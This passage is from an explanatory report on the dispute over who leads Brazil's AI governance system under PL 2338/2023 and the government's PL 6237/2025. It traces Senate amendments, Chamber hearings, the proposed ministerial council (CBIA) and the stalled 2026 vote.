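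This record counts against Data Privacy Brasil's amendment on sector rules. Under the Senate text, Anvisa could write AI rules for medical devices while the ANPD was still working on the general ones, and adjust them later if necessary. Under the amendment, Anvisa would have to wait for the ANPD's parameters. Congress could reduce the risk of delay by giving the ANPD a deadline for the parameters, after which sector regulators could write their rules without them.

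## How has the dispute changed the bill?

In 2021, the Chamber approved PL 21/2020, an AI bill whose Article 8 left regulation to sector bodies with technical competence in the subject. The Senate worked from a different bill, PL 2338/2023, most of which came from a draft by a commission of jurists that Pacheco set up in 2022. The jurists heard 54 speakers and received 103 written submissions, according to *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024). Gomes later recommended that the Senate shelve PL 21/2020.

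### Who leads in each version

Pacheco's original bill left the executive to choose the competent authority. The April 2024 draft included the SIA but named no coordinator, again leaving the choice to the executive. The ANPD asked for the role in May, and the draft of 18 June gave it to the agency. DataGuidance's *Brazil*, a legal news brief, reports that under this draft the ANPD would coordinate the SIA, reduce the gap between regulated and unregulated sectors, and be able to impose sanctions. The text the Senate passed in December kept the ANPD as coordinator.

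The bill moved away from the CNI's position on the ANPD's role during 2024. The timing suggests that the ANPD's request contributed to this change, but Gomes may have had other reasons, such as the cost of creating a new agency.

Other changes to the SIA were smaller. Gomes reworded the ANPD's residual role to favour the sector regulators, and Cade lost the membership it had in the April draft.

### What the Senate conceded

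Industry's allies in the Senate won more on companies' duties than on the SIA. In July 2024, Gomes ruled on 74 new amendments, one of them already withdrawn. He accepted five in full and seven in part. Five of these twelve concerned the SIA or self-regulation, and all dealt with standards and certification. For example, the competent authority would encourage companies to adopt internationally recognised standards. He rejected three amendments, from Senators Laércio Oliveira and Carlos Portinho, that would have changed the authority's powers or its sanctions. But he confirmed that sanctions would start later than the other rules on supervision, to give companies time to adapt.

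The changes to duties were larger. In June, Gomes agreed to remove from the high-risk list systems that assess how much debt a person can carry, and in July he corrected the text to match. The bank's loan system would therefore probably not be high-risk unless the Central Bank added it. In July he also required regulators to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm when they classify a system, and he rewrote the categories so they would not cover whole sectors. Later the Senate made the preliminary risk assessment voluntary.

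The final Senate text also weakened the labour protections that unions had wanted, according to *Brazil's AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Barbieri Advogados.

The June draft treated large automated systems that recommend or distribute online content as high-risk. In July, Gomes limited this category to systems that could pose relevant risks to the law's principles, and the December text removed them from the high-risk list.

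In July, however, he made no concessions to the critics on copyright. He rejected all eight amendments to that part of the bill, and the Senate kept a section on the use of protected works to train AI.

### What the lobbying evidence shows

Press accounts show that large companies opposed the bill, but they are weak evidence of which changes those companies caused. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reports that the bill attracted nearly 200 amendments and that the committee approved it after a deal between the party blocs. These facts and the reported resistance from the CNI, Google and Meta make it likely that industry pressure affected the bill, but they do not link any one company to a specific amendment.

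Gomes's reports are more precise because they list each amendment with its author and outcome. But they don't record who asked a senator to propose it, and a senator could propose the same amendment for a company, for voters or from conviction. The reports are better evidence of what industry failed to get. If the CNI lobbied against a central role for the ANPD in 2024, it did not succeed in the Senate.

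### Who spoke at the Chamber's hearings

The Chamber's special committee on the bill held 12 meetings between May and September 2025. In *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) studied who took part. They wrote the study for Data Privacy Brasil, which takes a side in the dispute and sent a speaker to the second hearing, though they state that the study does not express the organisation's position.

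The researchers followed every session and summarised the speeches. They did not count speakers at the first meeting, where deputies settled their work plan. They sorted the outside speakers at the other 11 meetings into four groups, using the affiliations on the attendance list. The private sector supplied 33.1% of these speakers, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and the technical-scientific community 15%.

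These figures add up to only 97.4%, probably because the 15% for the technical-scientific community is a mistake. The first three figures are averages of each group's share at the 11 hearings, and the same calculation gives 17.6% for that community. The method makes little difference to the main result, since a direct count from the study's tables also gives the private sector a third of the speakers (about 24 of 72).

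The study's classification of speakers is a bigger problem. Its "civil society" group includes the record industry's association, Pró-Música Brasil, and the book publishers' union, SNEL. Six of the 14 speakers in this group appeared at the two hearings on copyright. The study also counts Marcos Ferrari of the telecommunications association Conexis as civil society in one table and as private sector in another.

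Classifying the speakers at the governance hearing on 6 August 2025 as government, private sector or civil society explains little about the dispute over the ANPD. Government supplied four of the seven speakers, the private sector two and civil society one. Two of the four officials came from the Central Bank and Anatel, sector regulators with their own powers to protect, and the other two came from the ANPD and the Ministry of Justice. The two private speakers represented banks and insurers, which already have specialised regulators.

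The study counts who spoke at the hearings but does not measure their influence. It gives every speaker the same weight, whether or not a deputy acted on the speech, and it leaves out private meetings and written submissions. To measure influence, researchers would have to compare each group's requests with the text that the committee eventually produces. Rodrigues and colleagues chose not to examine whether companies had captured the hearings, so their count does not fully support their conclusion that the agenda still favours groups with more money and institutional capacity.

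Some speakers feared that the central role would overload the ANPD and wanted a new regulator, while others thought using existing agencies would be cheaper and legally safer.

### The government's own bill

Under Brazil's Constitution, only the president may introduce bills that create federal executive bodies or assign them duties, but a senator introduced PL 2338/2023. A court could strike down the bill's articles on the SIA for that reason alone. The Senate probably tried to avoid this problem by writing that the government "is authorised" to establish the SIA.

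The president sent Congress a separate bill, PL 6237/2025, on 8 December 2025. CGI.br (2026) describes it as a complement to PL 2338/2023 that avoids this defect. The new bill deals almost entirely with institutions. It doesn't list banned uses of AI or set fines, so the SIA would still depend on PL 2338/2023 for rules to enforce.

The government's bill changed who leads the SIA, although copying the Senate's version into a bill of its own would have fixed the defect. The bill puts a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) at the top (full text reproduced in Marques Junior, 2025). The council's members would be the head of the ANPD and the heads of up to five ministries, which the bill does not name.

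The CBIA would set national AI policy and approve strategic guidelines for regulation, which the ANPD and the sector regulators would implement. It would also set guidelines for coordinating the sector regulators' powers. It would have to consult the other members of the SIA first, but their advice would not bind it. The bill gives it no power to fine a company or overturn a decision in an individual case.

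This arrangement would reduce the ANPD's independence in practice. The agency would hold one of up to six seats, and the bill leaves the voting rules for later. Ministers might be able to approve guidelines the ANPD opposed and then expect it to carry them out. The sector regulators would have no seats, although a ministry on the council might speak for the agencies in its field.

Cria would keep its initials but change from a forum for regulators into an advisory committee of representatives from business and civil society, including people affected by AI.

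### What the ANPD would keep

The ANPD would still write binding general rules and act as residual regulator. Its rule-making power is in some ways clearer than in the Senate text. The three subjects of the binding rules are now listed only as examples, as Data Privacy Brasil had asked. The ANPD would have to consult the other bodies before issuing a general rule, but their contributions would be expressly non-binding, which is how Palma wanted Congress to define collaboration.

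Sector regulators would have to follow the binding general rules. The CNI had asked for the bill to give them the "prevailing" say on technical matters, but it contains no such clause.

The ANPD would have less power over enforcement. The sector regulators and the ANPD, "as residual regulator", could each carry out or order audits and move systems into a different risk category, but only within their own fields. The ANPD could still join a sector regulator in an investigation. The bill does not mention the preventive measures that the Senate text reserves for the ANPD.

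Congress would have to reconcile the two bills. If it passed both as they stand, a telecommunications company could argue that the ANPD's wider audit power had not survived. The general rules must also be necessary for meeting the obligations "in this Law", but PL 6237/2025 itself places hardly any obligations on companies. Unless Congress merged the bills or corrected the reference, a company could challenge a general rule on impact assessments as having no basis.

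### The two cases under PL 6237/2025

The Central Bank would still oversee a bank's loan system, and only it could order an audit of that system under the AI law. It would have to take account of the CBIA's guidelines and the ANPD's general rules.

Bodies outside the Central Bank would still give the borrower some protection. The ANPD and the CBIA could each propose classifying credit systems as high-risk, and the CBIA could require the Central Bank to open a review. The Central Bank would make the final decision after a regulatory impact analysis and public participation.

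The applicant to the clothes shops would notice less difference, because the ANPD would remain responsible for the recruitment program. But the CBIA would set guidelines on when a regulator may relax or waive a company's duties, so ministers could influence how strict the ANPD was. The CBIA would also work with other public bodies on guidelines to protect workers from the effects of AI.

The CBIA's coordination guidelines could also settle in advance which regulator oversees a bank that uses the program to hire tellers. The Senate text leaves this to agreement between the regulators.

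### Why the government changed the design

CDR claims that economic ministries shifted the government's position on AI regulation. The claim is plausible because a council of ministers would give those ministries a direct role, which the Senate text does not. But CDR is a party to the dispute, and its account cannot show what ministers said to each other.

The memorandum that accompanied PL 6237/2025 gives CDR's claim little support. The ministers of Management, Communications and Justice signed it, and those of Finance and Industry did not. This does not disprove the claim, because the memorandum describes the bill as the product of talks among several government bodies. Drafts or minutes from those talks would be much better evidence.

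### Reactions to the CBIA

CGI.br welcomed the collaborative design of both bills in a note it approved on 23 January 2026. It pointed out that the CBIA would replace the ANPD as the highest authority, but did not say which arrangement it preferred. CGI.br had some reason not to criticise the system's design, since its main request was a seat on Cria. It argued that it already does similar work, such as research on AI and advice on digital policy.

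The Brazilian Bar Institute (IAB) was also cautious. Four days after the government sent the bill, Marques Junior, the institute's director of committees, asked for a legal opinion on it. He noted that the bill altered the SIA in PL 2338/2023, but he took no position on it.

The bill gives each side some, but not all, of what it had asked for. The CNI's August 2025 list called for a central authority that only coordinates. Removing the ANPD's cross-sector audits moves towards that, but binding general rules do not. CDR wants a strong central authority. The CBIA would be strong, but ministers would control it, and people with complaints could not use it to challenge a company.

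In *Consensus emerges on AI governance as Brazil closes the year*, Baumert (2025) treated the two bills and a programme for data infrastructure as complementary parts of a national strategy. She expected results to take time, and this proved correct over the following year.

### The delay in the Chamber

The special committee had planned to publish its final report in December 2025. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, and the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, later agreed on 19 May 2026 for the report and 27 May for a vote of the full Chamber. They missed both dates, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026).

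*Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that in June Motta said the Chamber was still drafting its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate. Any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate, which can reject them. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

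Ribeiro has called for flexible governance, which could describe the CNI's model or the Senate's, since the Senate's already lets sector regulators write their own rules. In August 2026, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* quoted him as saying that Brazil "can't miss this opportunity" in the digital economy, but that does not show whom he would put in charge.

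Civil-society groups have objected to the lack of a public draft. Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* asks Ribeiro to release his text and leave time to analyze it before the committee votes. The request matters to the dispute over the ANPD because a few words in the articles on the SIA could decide which regulator prevails.

Copyright may also be holding up the bill, and an agreement on the ANPD would not settle that issue. In July 2026 the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros (2026) reported discussions in the Chamber about deleting all or part of the copyright section.

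The Chamber has moved faster on PL 4675/2025, a separate competition bill that some coverage calls the "PL das Big Techs". It passed the bill on 3 December 2026, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Debatedores pedem mudanças em projeto que regula mercados digitais*. The bill has a different rapporteur, Aliel Machado, and would create a unit within Cade to help decide on special duties for very large digital companies. Its passage shows that the Chamber could still approve major technology legislation after the elections, though it had yet to vote on PL 2338/2023.
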